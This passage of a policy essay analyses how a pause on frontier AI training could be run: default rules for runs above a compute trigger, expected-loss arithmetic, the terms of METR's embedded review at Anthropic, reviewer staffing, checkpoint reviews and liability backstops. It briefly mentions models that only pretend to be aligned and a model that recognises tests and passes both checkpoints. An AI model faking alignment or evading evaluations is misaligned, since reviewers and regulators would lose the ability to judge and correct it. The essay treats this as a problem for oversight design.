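In the example, four of the 20 runs above 10^25 are dangerous. If reviewers have time for only ten runs, chosen at random, and make no mistakes, the losses depend on what happens to the other ten. If runs are allowed unless blocked, those ten start without review, and on average two are dangerous. With H at $100 billion, the expected loss is $200 billion. If runs are stopped unless cleared, the ten wait, and on average eight are harmless. The expected loss is then $8 billion, even if a wait costs as much as a cancellation. Allowing unreviewed runs is the better default only if H is less than four times B. Reviewers could leave fewer dangerous runs unreviewed by examining the most suspicious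 ones first.

If training runs are allowed unless blocked, a slow review can have the same effect as no review, because the run may finish first. Anthropic finished two models during METR's eleven-week assessment.

The default also determines what happens if a government loses interest in the pause and cuts the reviewers' budget. "Allowed unless blocked" then becomes no pause at all, while "stopped unless cleared" becomes a ban on everything above the trigger. Developers who need clearance also have a reason to hand over records promptly and to want the agency properly staffed, whereas developers who can carry on until someone objects benefit from delay.

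Current proposals differ on whether AI systems are allowed by default, though most apply to release and not to training. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment once the bill's pause ended. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's June framework as allowing models by default but letting an agency block or withdraw those that posed an unacceptable risk. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Hawley and Blumenthal bill makes release conditional on taking part in government tests, so a developer could apparently do badly in the tests and still comply.

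Press accounts of Amodei's November proposal leave it unclear whether companies could train by default. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes a power to block training, under which a company could keep training until an official acted. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further, so a company would have to stop and show that it had met the threshold.

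Under the proposed waiting period, a company would have to wait before using its new model to develop the next one, and could then go ahead unless the regulator had objected in time. Regulators could extend the wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), but an overworked regulator would let most waits expire.

For two rival governments, banning runs above the compute trigger by default can preserve part of the advantage of a bright line. If a treaty bans these runs unless both governments clear them, a run they disagree about stays banned because it exceeds the trigger. Neither government has to accept the other's more lenient judgment of how dangerous a model will be. But each could refuse to clear the other's harmless runs simply to hold it back.

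### Who would do the reviewing?

Much of the recent evidence about outside reviewers comes from Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic said that anyone evaluating frontier models needs financial and operational independence, access that extends to how the models were trained, and freedom to publish. They also need enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model is only pretending to be aligned.

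METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. The last restriction could be a problem for a compute trigger, because reviewers who didn't know a model's parameter count would have to estimate its training compute from chip records. The blogger thezvi thinks AI companies have fallen short of the employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

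Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its review.

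METR's heavily redacted November assessment isn't a test of the new terms. McCandlish said in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, and acknowledged that the redactions made it harder for others to check.

Access doesn't make reviewers independent. CNA notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but regulators assign those examiners. Anthropic's June framework would have each developer hire at least one independent evaluator. Amodei's November proposal would leave required tests to state agencies or licensed third parties. If a developer could hire any licensed reviewer, reviewers who cleared runs quickly would get more work. The regulator could avoid this by assigning the reviewer and charging the developer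 a fee.

Review teams also need enough people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's internal documents.

Bot Mutiny says METR's assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 weeks of work. At that rate, reviewing 20 runs a year during a pause would take roughly 550 weeks of work, or about 12 full-time staff, and reviewing 100 would take about 60. A government could easily pay that many people, but finding them would be harder because few people outside AI companies have the skills. A licensing board might also need more time for each review, because it would be testing a model for several dangers, while METR was answering one question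 about one company.

Even with extra staff, it would still be unclear what question the reviewers should answer. Given METR's view of Anthropic's July models, reviewers could have cleared them if the question was whether the risk was acceptable, but might have stopped them if the company had to show it was below its warning threshold. A trigger reduces the number of such disputes because fewer runs are reviewed, but the remaining disputes are as hard as they would be under a capability standard alone.

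### Repairs and their costs

Lawmakers could lower the trigger to 10^24 FLOP so that reviewers would see the efficient model. In the loss example, they would see all 100 runs, and the expected loss would fall from $282 billion to $129 billion, the same as under the capability standard. But reviewers with five times as many cases and no extra staff would make more mistakes. If they missed more than about 45% of the dangerous runs, the lower trigger would do worse than the original one.

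Even a trigger of 10^24 could miss the post-training run and the model trained on a stronger model's outputs. MIRI's approval threshold of 10^22 is low enough to catch runs that small, and MIRI set it high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. But it would cover many more small developers, and inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters of chips.

Reviewers could also approve a run in stages. The developer would train up to an agreed amount of compute, hand over a checkpoint, and continue only if the partly trained model passed review. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants embedded evaluators to examine training pipelines and processes as well as finished models, which would give them the access to review checkpoints during training.

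If a run has two such checkpoints and each catches half of the dangerous models that reviewers have missed so far, the share they miss falls from 20% to 5%. With a trigger of 10^25, this reduces the loss only from $282 billion to $222 billion, because most of the loss comes from dangerous runs below the trigger, which have no checkpoints. With a trigger of 10^24, the loss falls from $129 billion to $39 billion, less than half the loss under MIRI's ban. That result depends on the checkpoints' errors being independent, but a model that recognised tests could pass both.

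Stopping a run for tests is also expensive. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, an idle day costs $4.8 million, and two three-day stops cost about $29 million. That is small compared with the harms in the example, but it gives developers a reason to press for shorter tests. They could save most of the money by using the chips for other work during the tests, but inspectors would then have to monitor that work.

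A separate capability ban, like the permanent one in the Sanders and Casar bill, could act as a backstop below the trigger. If it stopped one of the two dangerous runs below 10^25 in time, the expected loss under that trigger would fall from $282 billion to about $182 billion. But such runs would be hard to discover in time. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's June framework would require developers above the compute and financial thresholds to report serious security incidents within 15 days. The developer of the efficient model would fall below those thresholds and have no duty to tell anyone what it had built, so a backstop would need a reporting duty that covers everyone.

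A backstop also removes some of the certainty that the trigger gave small developers, who would again have to consider whether their models were dangerous. The law could limit this burden by letting the regulator stop any run but punishing only developers who disobeyed an order or knowingly trained a forbidden model.

Ordinary liability could serve part of the same purpose. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts might use compute as an indicator of whether harm was foreseeable. A developer that stayed below the trigger could then argue that its low compute use gave it no reason to expect harm. To block that argument, lawmakers could state that staying below the trigger is not evidence that a model is safe.
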